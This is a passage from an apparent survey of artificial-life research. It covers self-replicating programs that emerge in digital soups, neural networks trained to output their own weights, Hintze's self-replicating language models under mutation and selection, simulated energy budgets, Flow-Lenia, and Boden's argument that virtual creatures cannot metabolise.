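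This result favors mutation less than it may seem to, because it depends on choosing the bytes well. When all byte values were equally likely and one byte in 100 changed, mutation needed 440 million programs, almost 90 times as many as the soup. Interaction therefore works much better than blind mutation, but deliberately making instructions more common can work better still.

Interaction between programs affects whether replicators spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited how much programs could assemble new strings from pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but did not take over. A program that cannot overwrite others cannot spread. The first replicator arises by chance, and selection starts once it makes copies that can differ and compete.

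### Copying that shares its space

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to copying when programs also have another task. The experiment used 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The programs were placed on 32 grids of 128 by 128 cells, and each grid had its own polynomial to evaluate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops.

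Before an interaction, the simulator runs a program alone on three inputs. A program that gets any of them wrong interacts with probability 0.3. One that gets all three right interacts with probability

p = 1 − Ck/512

where k is the average number of instructions it ran, up to a limit of 512, and C sets the penalty for running longer. At the usual C of 0.3, a program that stops after 64 instructions has a probability of 0.96, and one that never stops has 0.7. The simulator then joins two programs, runs them and separates them as in BFF. In 95% of cases the partner is a neighbour, and otherwise it can come from any grid. A correct answer gives a program more opportunities to interact but does not copy it.

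In 100 runs per condition over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials. The first successful replicators consisted of a two-byte pattern, a load followed by a push, repeated until it filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell, because these replicators had no room for other code. Replicators that used LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. These can copy themselves with only four bytes, which leaves 28 for calculation.

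The shift to LDIR also happened without the polynomials, but more slowly. The delay was not due to fewer opportunities to interact, since every program interacted with probability 1 in those runs. LDIR replicators withstood mutation better, which explains why they took over even without the polynomials. The polynomials gave them a further advantage, because a program with spare bytes could both copy itself and pass the test.

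Across 800 runs with eight values of C, programs used fewer instructions when the penalty for long runs was higher (a rank correlation of −0.61), mainly because they evolved to halt once they had the answer. Some programs halted only during the test. To do this, they used a register, a small storage slot in the processor, that holds the input during the test and is always zero during an interaction. This conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was only 0.21 and most programs did not use it.

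The penalty also differs from the energy budget that agents have in free-running worlds. A slow program loses some chances to interact, but it does not die from running out of a resource.

### Copying on a budget

In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues made energy part of the execution of every program. Their population has 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. Each receives 24 units of energy per epoch, can store up to 255, and uses one unit for every instruction. When two programs meet, both run at once on the joined string, and their energy determines who acts next:

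probability that program i acts next = Eᵢ / (Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

A program with 200 units therefore acts four times as often as a partner with 50. No single command reproduces a program, so it has to overwrite its partner with its own code before the energy or time runs out.

The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. Suppose copying uses 11 units, the length of a short handwritten replicator, and a theft takes 16. The changes in a program's energy over one encounter are then:

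| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and standard models with random partners and no memory predict that stealing will win.

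In the main experiments, with ten runs of six million epochs per condition, self-copying programs evolved and rarely stole, even when the simulator chose partners at random. Jha and colleagues call this cooperation, but it is cooperation only in a very narrow sense, because a program that doesn't steal still reproduces by erasing its partner.

One proposed explanation is that programs that steal run out of energy before they finish copying. Two programs with no energy saved from earlier have 48 units between them. In the researchers' simplified model, a program that steals does so with each of its 11 writes, so it uses or destroys 11 × (1 + 0.2δ) units, where δ is the size of each theft. This is more than the 48 units available when δ is above about 16.8. In a test without mutation, stealing did fall sharply when δ rose from 16 to 32.

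This explanation fits a broader set of experiments less well. Thieves made up 7.5% of the population at δ = 24 but 30% at δ = 64, where they should have starved more quickly. Making theft more efficient had little effect. Thieves made up 21% of the population when they kept 25% of what they took and 20% when they kept 95%. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasteful theft suppresses stealing only when copying can itself evolve. They support this with a separate model in which thieves take over if reproduction depends on energy after an encounter, but non-thieves win if it depends on energy before the encounter. The model shows that timing can matter, but not that it explains what happened among the Z80 programs.

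The result also depends on the rules. In a supplementary experiment, the program with more energy always acted first and the supply of free energy stopped above 128 units. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population.

When programs interacted only with their neighbours, and energy was plentiful in some areas and scarce in others, efficient replicators appeared first in the energy-rich areas and later spread to the poor ones. When programs interacted with random partners instead, they remained simple and low in energy.

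Jha and colleagues also let programs earn energy by doing addition. Two partners could each add a constant to their own input for a moderate reward, or add their two inputs together for a larger one. Programs evolved to prefer the joint sum when they could read each other's input directly, but success at it collapsed when they had to find their own way to communicate their inputs. Communication was therefore a separate and difficult problem, even where self-replication had evolved from random programs.

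### Is copying hidden in the instruction set?

All of these languages have instructions that copy data. BFF's copy one byte at a time, while LDIR can copy an entire program. Cotler and colleagues argue that these replicators mainly copy a description, while the interpreter that runs the code does the construction. In von Neumann's terms, the programs use their bytes both as instructions and as data, but they never build the machine that reads those bytes. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) similarly contrasts BFF's fixed interpreter with Barricelli's early worlds, where the "norms" define the rules of interaction.

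Every replicator relies on the physics around it. A bacterium does not encode the chemistry that makes the two strands of DNA pair up, and von Neumann's machine did not encode the rules of its grid. Cotler and colleagues constructed a cellular automaton that can run any computation, yet proved that its rules cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. Dependence on physics therefore does not disqualify a replicator, but it matters how much of the copying the physics does.

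Adami and LaBar offer a way to measure this. If Nₑ of N possible programs can replicate, the information that a replicator has to supply is

I = −log₂(Nₑ/N)

in bits. A language with an instruction that meant "replicate the entire program" would bring this close to zero for long programs, since almost any of them would contain it. For Avida's 914 replicators among 209 billion programs, it is about 28 bits. BFF's rate of one in 29 million gives about 25 bits. These replicators are therefore far from automatic, but they are also far simpler than anything a cell contains.

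Cicala and colleagues ran a more direct test by disabling LDIR and two related instructions. Programs then evolved a loop around LDD, which copies only one byte at a time. That replicator needed about 11 bytes instead of four and spread much more slowly. Without the polynomials to speed it up, the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Evolution can therefore assemble a copying routine from smaller parts, although one of those parts, LDD, is itself a copying instruction.

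Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then may jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in a modified version. Either replicator often took over the soup when the researchers planted it, but none arose from random bytes in either language in billions of executions. The objection is therefore partly right. Nobody wrote the replicators in the BFF or Z80 soups, but the designers of those soups had chosen systems in which a short string of bytes could copy itself.

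### From programs to neural agents

The agents in Polyworld and in the world of Bejjani and colleagues could not have evolved a way to reproduce without the built-in routine. Their networks can move a body, eat or attack, but no sequence of these actions reads a genome or writes a new one. The absence of self-replication in these worlds is therefore not evidence that it would be hard to evolve. For it to evolve, a designer would have to let agents read and change the numbers that define a network, as BFF programs can read and change their own bytes.

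Success with programs would not guarantee success with networks. A four-byte routine can copy any 32-byte program, including itself. A network in the world of Bejjani and colleagues has at least 10,000 weights, and a copying mechanism would have to find each one and reproduce it accurately enough for the offspring to copy itself too. Researchers have trained networks to output their own weights, but that training gave them a goal, which the random programs did not have. Self-copying networks might also be possible but never appear, as happened with replicators in SUBLEQ.

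With a built-in "reproduce" action, the way programs copy themselves cannot evolve. Cicala and colleagues found that when programs did their own copying, their method changed in response to the other demands on them. A built-in action may still be the better choice for research mainly about behaviour. When the researchers replaced evolved copying with an automatic routine, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and solved more of the harder polynomials.

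## Neural networks that copy themselves

A neural network's weights determine what it does, but the network normally cannot read them. Researchers have worked around this by training networks to output their own weights and by having language models write programs that train the models' offspring.

### The neural quine

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) similarly trained a network to output its own weights. The network outputs one weight at a time, because a network has many more weights than outputs. A single layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs already has 10,000 weights. The input specifies a connection, and the only output is the network's estimate of that connection's weight. Repeating this for all 20,100 trainable weights produces a full copy.

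Training tries to reduce the total squared error

L = Σ (f(c) − w_c)²

where w_c is the weight of connection c and f(c) is the network's estimate of it. The difficulty is that every adjustment to the network also changes the weights it has to predict. The best gradient method reduced the error from 90.16 to 32.10, which means that a typical estimate was still wrong by 0.040. The researchers then alternated training with a step that replaced the network's weights with its own estimates. After ten rounds the error was 0.86 and a typical estimate was wrong by 0.0065.

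There is also a trivial solution in which every weight is zero. The network then outputs zero for every connection and copies itself perfectly, but it can do nothing else. When Chang and Lipson repeatedly replaced the weights without any training in between, the network quickly shrank to this "zero quine". Even with training, small weights reduce the measured error. If a network gets every weight wrong by half, each error is 0.05 when the weights are about 0.1, but 0.005 when they are about 0.01. The total squared error is a hundred times smaller in the second case, although the copy is no better in proportion. Chang and Lipson checked the weights of their best network and found them to be of ordinary size.

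Chang and Lipson also trained a network to copy itself and recognise handwritten digits. It recognised 90.41% of the digits, compared with 96.33% for an identical network that did not have to copy itself. Its copying improved at first, then got much worse while its digit recognition kept improving. They compare this to starving animals, whose bodies put survival before reproduction. The comparison is loose, because they chose how much each kind of error counted in training. In an evolving population, a network that lost the ability to copy itself would leave no descendants, however well it recognised digits.

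*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that a network that outputs its own weights is hardly a self-replicator, because it depends on outside machinery for training and copying. Something else has to request each weight and put the network's outputs into a new network. The paper adds that a network trained only to output its weights cannot evolve by itself.

### Copies that can copy themselves

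A network that can copy itself once may still have offspring that cannot copy themselves. In *Self-replication in neural networks* (2022), Gabor, Illium and colleagues studied networks that take a weight's value and position as input and output a new value for that weight. Such a network can do this to its own weights or to those of another network.

*Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) gives the group's definition of successful copying. A network with weights v₁, v₂ and so on is a fixed point up to ε if applying it to itself gives weights w₁, w₂ and so on with

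|wᵢ − vᵢ| < ε for every i

With ε = 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.50 must produce a value between 0.49 and 0.51. The zero network satisfies this definition, but so does any network that returns each weight's value unchanged. Gabor and colleagues found that gradient-based training easily produces non-trivial self-replicators.

However, the definition covers only one round of copying. An error of 0.001 grows to about 0.12 after 50 rounds if each round multiplies it by 1.1, but almost disappears if each round multiplies it by 0.9. A lineage therefore needs a network whose copying shrinks small errors.

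In *Recursively Fertile Self-replicating Neural Agents*, Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev (2021) looked for networks whose offspring remain able to reproduce. In a later review of related work, Randazzo explains that neural quines naturally drift away from their starting point. To prevent this, the researchers had to keep part of the system fixed and add noise during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. Their system could produce flowers in arguably infinitely many colours, but it produced only flowers.

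Errors also stop accumulating if a network uses only whole numbers. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) designed networks in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each unit adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The totals are whole numbers, so noise smaller than one half cannot change the result. A fixed network stores other networks as data and runs them. One stored network, with 143 units, reads a description of itself, builds a copy, copies the description and transfers control. Norton proved that this network reproduces exactly in every generation, but a person designed both it and the larger network that runs it.

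### Patterns in a neural grid

In a neural cellular automaton, the same small neural network updates every cell. In *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata*, Sinapayen (2023) trained such a network to turn one picture of a bacterium into two.

At first, replication stopped after one division because the copies differed slightly from the original, and the network had learned to divide only the original. Sinapayen solved this by replacing half of the starting pictures in each round of training with the network's own earlier output. The network then learned to divide imperfect bacteria too.

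In another version, an egg grew into a fish, which moved left and laid a new egg. Sinapayen followed lineages for 100 generations and treated the state of each egg as its DNA. Changes in the egg affected the fish, and the fish passed them on to the next egg. In one lineage, a forked stripe appeared at generation 82 and later fish inherited it. The program had no instruction to mutate the eggs or fish. The mutations probably arose because it updated a random half of the cells at each step, but versions without this randomness also produced some inherited changes.

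Sinapayen always continued with the first egg, so there was no selection. Each new generation also had to move to an empty grid, because the patterns crowded one another instead of competing for space. Sinapayen notes that a network trained on fish and lizards never produces a flower. Randazzo likewise describes the variation as "bounded".

In these experiments, patterns on the grid copy themselves, but the network does not reproduce. Its weights stay the same and determine how the grid changes. *From Text to Life* (2024) calls this pattern-level self-replication and distinguishes it from system-level self-replication, in which a system copies itself or its components.

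### Language models that train their offspring

Self-copying networks can evolve if their copying errors are inherited and affect how many offspring they leave. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, trained networks to copy a genotype, so that copying mistakes became mutations. Each network's performance on a classification task determined its fertility. The population of 1,000 networks adapted over 6,000 generations, and its mutation rate also evolved.

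In Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the genome also specifies how the network is trained. The genome is the text of a computer program. A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, runs this program, and the program builds a small language model and trains it to reproduce the genome's text. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and samples its output one byte at a time. This output becomes the next generation's genome. The genome serves both as instructions to run and as text to copy, as in von Neumann's scheme.

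The box draws each byte at random from the probabilities the model gives, so it sometimes picks a wrong one. These errors are the mutations. The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and a model with about 1.2 million parameters. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If errors affect each byte independently, a 70% chance of an exact copy means about one error in 5,000 bytes.

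All the mutations in this ancestor's offspring were fatal, because almost any change broke the program. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. A mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in one offspring's comments, and all 20 of its children inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. Non-fatal mutations were therefore heritable.

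An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the ancestral genomes and the code around them. Hintze also asked other language models to write a self-replicating genome, and five flagship models and two open-weight models succeeded. These replicators were therefore designed, though not by a person. Evolution changed only how well they copied themselves and, in one experiment, how well they did a task.

### Better copying by selection

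To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze needed an ancestor that copied itself poorly. The new ancestor had a tiny model and a very low learning rate, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 "gene" lines that controlled the model's size and training. Mutations in these lines could change the copying process without breaking the program.

Each organism in a population of 100 had the same computing budget, B. Developing the organism used an amount C, and each offspring used R of what remained, so an organism that developed successfully had

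k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, the ancestor had 24. The box pooled all offspring and picked 100 at random for the next generation. It did not score them, so accurate copiers gained only by leaving more offspring that worked.

In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked. By generation 16, exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92% of a working organism's offspring. If the genome stayed about the same length, errors fell from about one in 950 bytes to one in 33,000. Two mutations explain most of the improvement:

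| Organism | Change | Computing used to develop | Exact copies among offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| Generation 2 | Slightly wider model, more training steps | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| Generation 3 | Higher learning rate, different stopping point | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

Each mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two gene lines. All 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations. This is good evidence of selection, because Hintze could identify the mutations, measure their benefit and watch them spread. But the improvement was modest in that the mutations largely undid settings chosen to make the ancestor copy badly.

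In an earlier experiment, Hintze selected organisms for using few resources to develop, without considering whether their offspring worked. One mutant with broken genes barely trained its model, and it used so few resources that it accounted for 99 of the 100 parents chosen in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

### Adaptation and drift

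Hintze next tested whether a replicator could evolve to do something besides copy itself. The genome of one lineage contained a controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has four sensors with a gap between them, so it cannot always tell the blocks apart from a single reading and must remember earlier ones. The controller is a table of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory.

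The first controller got 47.5% of the trials right, about as many as a random one. At each step, the box scored the controllers of 20 offspring and continued with the best-scoring offspring that could reproduce. After eight steps, the controller was better than any controller without memory could be, and at step 107 it got every trial right. When Hintze disabled its memory, it got only half the trials right, so the lineage had evolved to use memory.

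This is a real adaptation, but the experiment supplied much of what made it possible. Selection in the box was based on a score, and the ancestor included code that changed about four letters of the controller in each offspring while copying nearly everything else accurately. The self-copying language model could carry an evolving controller, but it had no clear advantage in evolving one, since an ordinary program that directly mutated the table improved about as fast.

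Parts of the genome that did not affect selection gradually changed. One lineage carried a short story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes over 300 steps. Another carried 100 facts, and mutations altered 26 of them in 300 steps. In the lineage with the game controller, a mutation eventually damaged the code that varied the controller, which could then no longer produce three of the 12 possible letters. A replicator can therefore lose some of its ability to evolve if selection acts only on its current performance.

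### When the weights are the genome

Training a new model for every child takes a lot of computation. Hintze also tried a version in which the child inherits the parent's weights directly. The model still outputs a program, but this program copies the weights and makes small random changes to some of them. In this version the weights are the genome, and the text they produce determines how the organism copies itself and how well it plays the game.

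Hintze evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The populations began with controllers that got 50% of the trials right, and the organisms that still worked improved on average to only 57–60%. No population came close to a perfect controller. The share of organisms that could reproduce fell over time, and faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out through mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them.

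The same random mutations affected both the copying code and the controller. About 70% of the text was code, so most mutations that changed the text were likely to break something. The successful lineage in the previous experiment had avoided this problem by varying mainly its controller.

In twelve populations at the highest rate, however, the organisms evolved a two-byte change that turned the mutation instruction into a comment. From then on they copied their weights exactly, with no differences between parent and child for 20 generations, and evolution stopped.

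Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 more populations by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero, but all 80 died out. At the lowest mutation rate, a model with 10,761 weights averages only about 0.03 mutations per child, so roughly 97% of children are exact copies, and very few could become parents under the new rule. At higher rates, more children differed from their parents, but they were also more likely to be broken.

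### Why accurate copying can end evolution

Evolution needs some copying errors, but most errors that have any effect are harmful. An organism that makes fewer errors usually has more surviving offspring, so selection tends to reduce the mutation rate, even if a higher rate would help its descendants adapt in the long run.

Suppose 30% of children die from copying errors, one child in 10,000 has a useful mutation, and one organism in a population of 100 starts to copy itself perfectly. In each generation, its descendants increase by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, relative to the others. Unless they die out by chance early on, they become the majority after about 13 generations. In that time, the population produces about 1,300 children, so there is at most a 12% chance that any of them has a useful mutation. The perfect copiers will probably take over before a better rival appears, and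 after that no new rival can arise.

Hintze explains that chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep mutation rates in living organisms above zero. A computer can copy a file perfectly with almost no extra resources, so a digital replicator that controls its own copying can lose the ability to evolve.

How often this would happen is less clear. Only 12 of the 400 populations froze, all at one mutation rate and through the same small change to their code. In a larger population, or one spread over many places, some organisms that still mutated might survive long enough for an improvement to arise. Replicators trained anew in each generation also have some protection against freezing, because sampling from a model always leaves a chance of error.

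Built-in reproduction avoids the problem too, because agents such as those of Bejjani and colleagues cannot turn off the simulator's mutations.

### Larger language models

Most of Hintze's replicators store no information except their own genome. A useful language model would also have to pass on what it has learned from training. To test this, Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained model. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write a self-replicating genome, so Hintze first trained it to produce one.

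The new model learned to copy the genome almost exactly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. After training on about two billion tokens (pieces of text), it beat random guessing on seven standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. The training took about two days on a powerful rented processor. Hintze estimates that training 100 children, each on five times as much text, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Each further generation would probably lose more knowledge.

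Hintze concludes that replicating a large language model by teaching is currently infeasible, both technically and economically. Copying a model's weights as a file is much cheaper and loses nothing, but it produces no variation, so a line of exact copies would not evolve.

### Copying in free-running worlds

No free-running world described here has produced a neural network that evolved its own copying mechanism. Despite its title, *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) describes a system in which the simulator copies the networks. Every living cell in the grid has its own network of 44 parameters. Nobody scores the cells, and distinct lineages spread and compete. When a cell inherits a network, the simulator picks a living neighbour at random, copies its network and adds mutations. The networks affect which cells live, and so which networks can be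 copied.

Hintze's population of 100 comes closer, because the models produced their own genomes and competed without a task score. But a language model designed the first working copying mechanism. Hintze leaves open how such a replicator could arise without a designer.

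## Experiments on energy, and whether simulated metabolism counts

Most free-running simulations give each agent an energy budget. Programmers write the budget's rules, so dependence on energy is nearly always built in, and agents can evolve ways to cope with it. A few systems set stricter conditions, either limiting the total amount of matter or letting an organism exist only while its parts maintain one another.

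### The energy budget

An agent's energy at the next time step is

E′ = E + F − b − nN − kK − a

Here E is the agent's present energy, F is the energy in the food it eats, b is the basal energy it uses to stay alive, and a is the energy its action uses. Its network has N neurons, which each use n units of energy, and K connections, which each use k. The agent dies if E′ is zero or less.

*Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (Hahm, 2025) describes a simulation in which each agent uses a basal 0.1 units of energy per step and a parent gives each child 50 units. Neurons use no energy in this simulation, but suppose each one used 0.001 units per step and each connection 0.0002. A mutation that added a neuron with five connections would then increase the agent's energy use by 0.002 units per step. If the agent had been eating 0.15 units per step, the neuron would have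 to raise that to at least 0.152, an increase of 1.3%, to make up for the energy it used.

Agents reproduce using the energy left after upkeep. Ignoring the energy used by actions, this agent saves 0.05 units per step and needs 1,000 steps to save the 50 units for a child. With a useless extra neuron, it saves 0.048 units per step and needs 1,042 steps. In a famine, when it eats only 0.105 units per step, the same neuron uses 40% of the energy the agent would otherwise save. A fixed upkeep per neuron therefore selects against useless neurons most strongly when food is scarce.

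The budget also determines what happens to a child born with too little energy. Suppose a newborn has a 1 in 200 chance of finding its first meal at each step. With 50 units it can search for 500 steps and has a 92% chance of eating before it starves. With 5 units it can search for only 50 steps, and its chance falls to 22%. But ten such children take no more energy from the parent than one well-supplied child, and on average 2.2 of them find food. A parent can therefore do better by having many poorly supplied children, unless a newborn must first use, say, 20 units to grow, in which case all ten die. Evolution cannot adjust this trade-off in Hahm's simulation or in the world of Bejjani and colleagues, because the parent always gives a fixed amount.

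Bejjani and colleagues tested the effects of poor health at birth. Agents can use energy to restore their health. In one set of runs, newborns started with 1 health point instead of 5 and healed half as fast. Populations in these runs were slightly smaller, and agents attacked less often and moved slightly more. The researchers suggest that weak newborns have to concentrate on finding food before they can do much else.

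### Changing the energy rules

The clearest evidence that energy rules affect what evolves comes from the Beach map, where some populations evolved to walk inland and "mine" the biomass left by dead agents. Bejjani and colleagues varied two rules on this map and ran each setting four times. One rule was the rate at which new energy grows on free biomass. Agents mined consistently when this rate was at least 0.0003, about 3% of the usual 0.01.

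Starting with biomass in more cells also made mining more reliable and extinction rarer. In runs that survived, populations peaked at an average of 1,608 agents when one cell in 16 started with biomass, and at 5,353 when half the cells did. The researchers again point to the greater number of mutations in larger populations, but richer worlds may also give poor foragers more time to improve. Scarcity did not encourage mining to evolve, as populations in very poor worlds tended to die out first.

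Hahm kept the energy rules fixed and varied the animals' brains, bodies and surroundings. The simplest animals were wheeled robots on a flat plane with 150 blocks of food. A robot could eat a block only if it was facing the block from within two metres. A robot needed 100 units of energy to clone itself, half of which went to the child. Two robots could also mate if they met, had enough energy and both activated the mating output.

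The program topped up the population whenever it fell below 50, mostly by breeding from stored animals that had scored well. The score rewarded moving away from the birthplace, looking at food, eating and reproducing. Hahm measured success by the share of living animals that were born to other animals rather than added by the program. This share was highest for animals with a simple neural network whose connections changed with experience, peaking at 57% about seven minutes into the two-hour runs. Animals that acted at random achieved almost nothing, so the others had evolved useful behaviour. But the program still had to supply many of the animals, and its score favoured eating and reproduction.

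Food may have limited this result as much as intelligence did. Hahm's description implies that each of the 150 blocks grew by 0.02 units per step. If so, the world produced at most 3 units per step, while the minimum population of 50 animals used 5. Once the animals had eaten any stored food, new growth could keep only about 30 of them alive, however intelligent they were. Hahm also suspects that competition for food explains why even the best animals ate only about 500 units in a lifetime, although they could eat a full block of 100 in two seconds.

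Neurons use no energy in either simulation. They do in Werld, but its one reported run is not enough to tell whether this energy use caused brains to shrink after famines. Network size can affect survival even when neurons use no energy. On a 256 by 256 map, Bejjani and colleagues found that every population with the smallest networks died out, as did half of those with the largest. On a map four times the area, both kinds survived and mined in every run. To test the effect of neurons' energy use, a researcher would have to run the same world with and without it, and check that mutation alone does not make networks shrink.

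### Matter that cannot disappear

An energy account is only a number, and the agent's body stays the same whether that number is high or low. In a cellular automaton, an organism can instead be a pattern on the grid that lasts only while the activity of its cells maintains it. Lenia is a cellular automaton whose cells can hold any value between 0 and 1. Some of its patterns look like swimming microbes, but most settings produce patterns that vanish or spread over the whole grid.

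Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, treat these values as amounts of matter, which can move but cannot appear or disappear. At each step, the program calculates how attractive every location is, based on the matter around it. Matter then flows according to

flow = (1 − α) × (pull towards attractive places) − α × (slope of crowding)

where α rises from 0 to 1 as a cell fills up. With the usual settings, α is 0.25 in a cell at half the critical density, so attraction has three times the weight of crowding. The shares that a cell sends out, including what it keeps, always add up to everything it had. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) compares this to a system of particles moving on a grid. When Plantec and colleagues tried 105 random settings in both systems, most produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, while the same settings mostly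 produced empty or exploding ones in Lenia.

Matter in Flow-Lenia can also carry a genome, a list of numbers that affects how the matter responds to its surroundings. When matter from several places arrives in one cell, the whole cell takes on one of the arriving genomes, usually one that came with a lot of matter. A creature can therefore grow only by converting other creatures' matter to its own genome. In a second version, creatures constantly lose mass and have to eat food to replace it. In a third, the program removes patches of matter at random and adds new creatures in one corner.

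Plantec and colleagues thought that a need for food might make evolution more active. They ran each version five times and tracked activity using measures that rise when genomes spread and last. These measures also depend on total matter, which the second and third versions do not keep constant. After the researchers corrected for this, the basic version had the highest average activity, although the version with food caught up towards the end. The version with random removal was far behind. The uncorrected results had seemed to confirm the idea. The researchers counted even almost identical genomes as separate species in these comparisons, so the differences may partly reflect trivial variation.

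Flow-Lenia has built-in conservation of matter and a built-in need for food, but in different versions. The basic version conserves matter without requiring creatures to eat, while the version with food allows the total amount of matter to change. Bejjani and colleagues' world combines the two more successfully, because its total biomass is constant while each agent's energy runs down.

### Bodies that need upkeep

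*Biomaker CA* (Randazzo and Mordvintsev, 2023) simulates plants made of many cells, each of which needs two nutrients at every step. Roots take one from the earth and leaves take the other from the air, so a root cell dies unless its neighbours pass it what the leaves have collected. Cells can pass on nutrients, specialise or create new cells. A flower can make a seed. Reproduction uses some of the flower's nutrients, and the seed gets the rest. A flower that reproduces too early will probably make a seed with too few nutrients to survive, so the amount of nutrients plants give their seeds can evolve.

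Random settings almost never produce a plant that can grow and reproduce, so Randazzo and Mordvintsev designed the first plants by hand. This built in both the need for nutrients and a workable way to meet it. Evolution could still improve on the design. In a harsh environment where plants aged quickly, 7 of 16 populations descended from a hand-designed plant died out within 1,000 steps. The researchers then took 16 plants from a population that had survived 6,200 steps and started a new population from each, and only one died out. The researchers used no score to select plants, but all 16 came from a single successful population and may have inherited their advantage from one ancestor.

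Dead plants also change the world, because a cell that dies with earth nutrients left turns into earth. In an environment where nutrients came from only two corners, no population died out within 1,000 steps, but between 3 and 13 of every 16 died out within 10,000, depending on the type of plant and how it mutated. In one longer run, the world had become a huge heap of earth after about 38,000 steps, and the last plants died soon afterwards.

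In *Evolved ecosystems* (Johansson, 2017), the organisms' bodies evolve. A network in each genome determines which type of cell goes where, including cells that gather light, digest dead matter or sting other organisms to steal their energy. A 14-day run that started from one motionless organism produced separate lineages of plants, decomposers and predators. Some predators lived in a small lake at the bottom of a slope and ate organisms that slid in. At the end, about 91% of all cells gathered light, 6% digested dead matter and 0.2% stung. Johansson built in the ways of obtaining energy, but the lineages that specialised in them evolved, at least in this one run.

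### A metabolism that nobody designed

Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021), in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry*, start with much less. Their simulated chemistry has three kinds of atom, the letters S, K and I, which come from a minimal system of logic. Letters join into expressions, and expressions react by three rules:

I f → f + I

K f g → f + g + K

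S f g x + x → f x (g x) + S

In the original logic, a calculation can delete letters or create extra copies of them from nothing. Kruszewski and Mikolov balanced the rules so that every letter on the left also appears on the right. The third rule puts x into the product twice, so the reaction can happen only if a second copy of x is available in the surroundings. Expressions also join and split at random, but much less often.

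The expression SII(SII) shows how a metabolism can result:

| Reaction | Expression afterwards | Taken in | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SII(SII) | | |
| S | I(SII)(I(SII)) | SII | S |
| I | SII(I(SII)) | | I |
| I | SII(SII) | | I |

After three reactions, the expression returns to its original form. It has absorbed one SII and released it as separate letters, much as an animal breaks down food. If the surroundings run out of SII, the cycle stops. This expression only maintains itself, but others also copied themselves in each cycle. They appeared in a single run that began with only separate letters, and the researchers did not intervene.

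In this simulation, the structures and their dependence on a supply of matter emerged together. Nobody gave the structures an energy account or specified what they should consume. However, the balanced rules were built in, as was the high speed of the useful reactions compared with random joining and splitting. Self-copying alone is also not enough to count as evolution.

### Boden's argument

Strong artificial life is the view that a creature existing only in a computer could literally be alive. Boden argues that this is impossible because life requires metabolism in the full sense, which means building and maintaining a body, and a virtual creature has no body.

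In Boden's view, an energy account does not count as metabolism because it only represents energy. An agent with 500 units in its account draws no more electricity than one with 5. Machines can store real energy, however. Around 1950, the neurologist Grey Walter built small robots called Elmer and Elsie, which drove around and returned to recharge their batteries. In the published version of the paper, from 1999, Boden accepts that some robots could count as alive if metabolism meant only having and using their own energy supply. They do not meet the stricter definition of metabolism because engineers made their bodies and the robots do nothing to maintain them.

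Boden's most demanding example is *Creatures*, a computer game from the 1990s. Its animals, called norns, have neural networks of about 1,000 neurons and a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals, with reactions that represent digestion, hormones and immunity. Their main designer, Steve Grand, regarded them as primitive living things. Boden replies that a norn contains no glucose and doesn't actually digest anything. More detail would make the simulation more accurate, but it would still be a simulation.

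The argument depends mainly on its first premise, that metabolism in the full sense is essential to life. Boden points out that biology has confirmed how central metabolism is, and she fairly asks those who want to drop it from the definition of life for a reason that does not already assume life is abstract. But all the organisms biologists have studied live on one planet, so the fact that they all metabolise cannot prove that all living things must.

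### Autopoiesis

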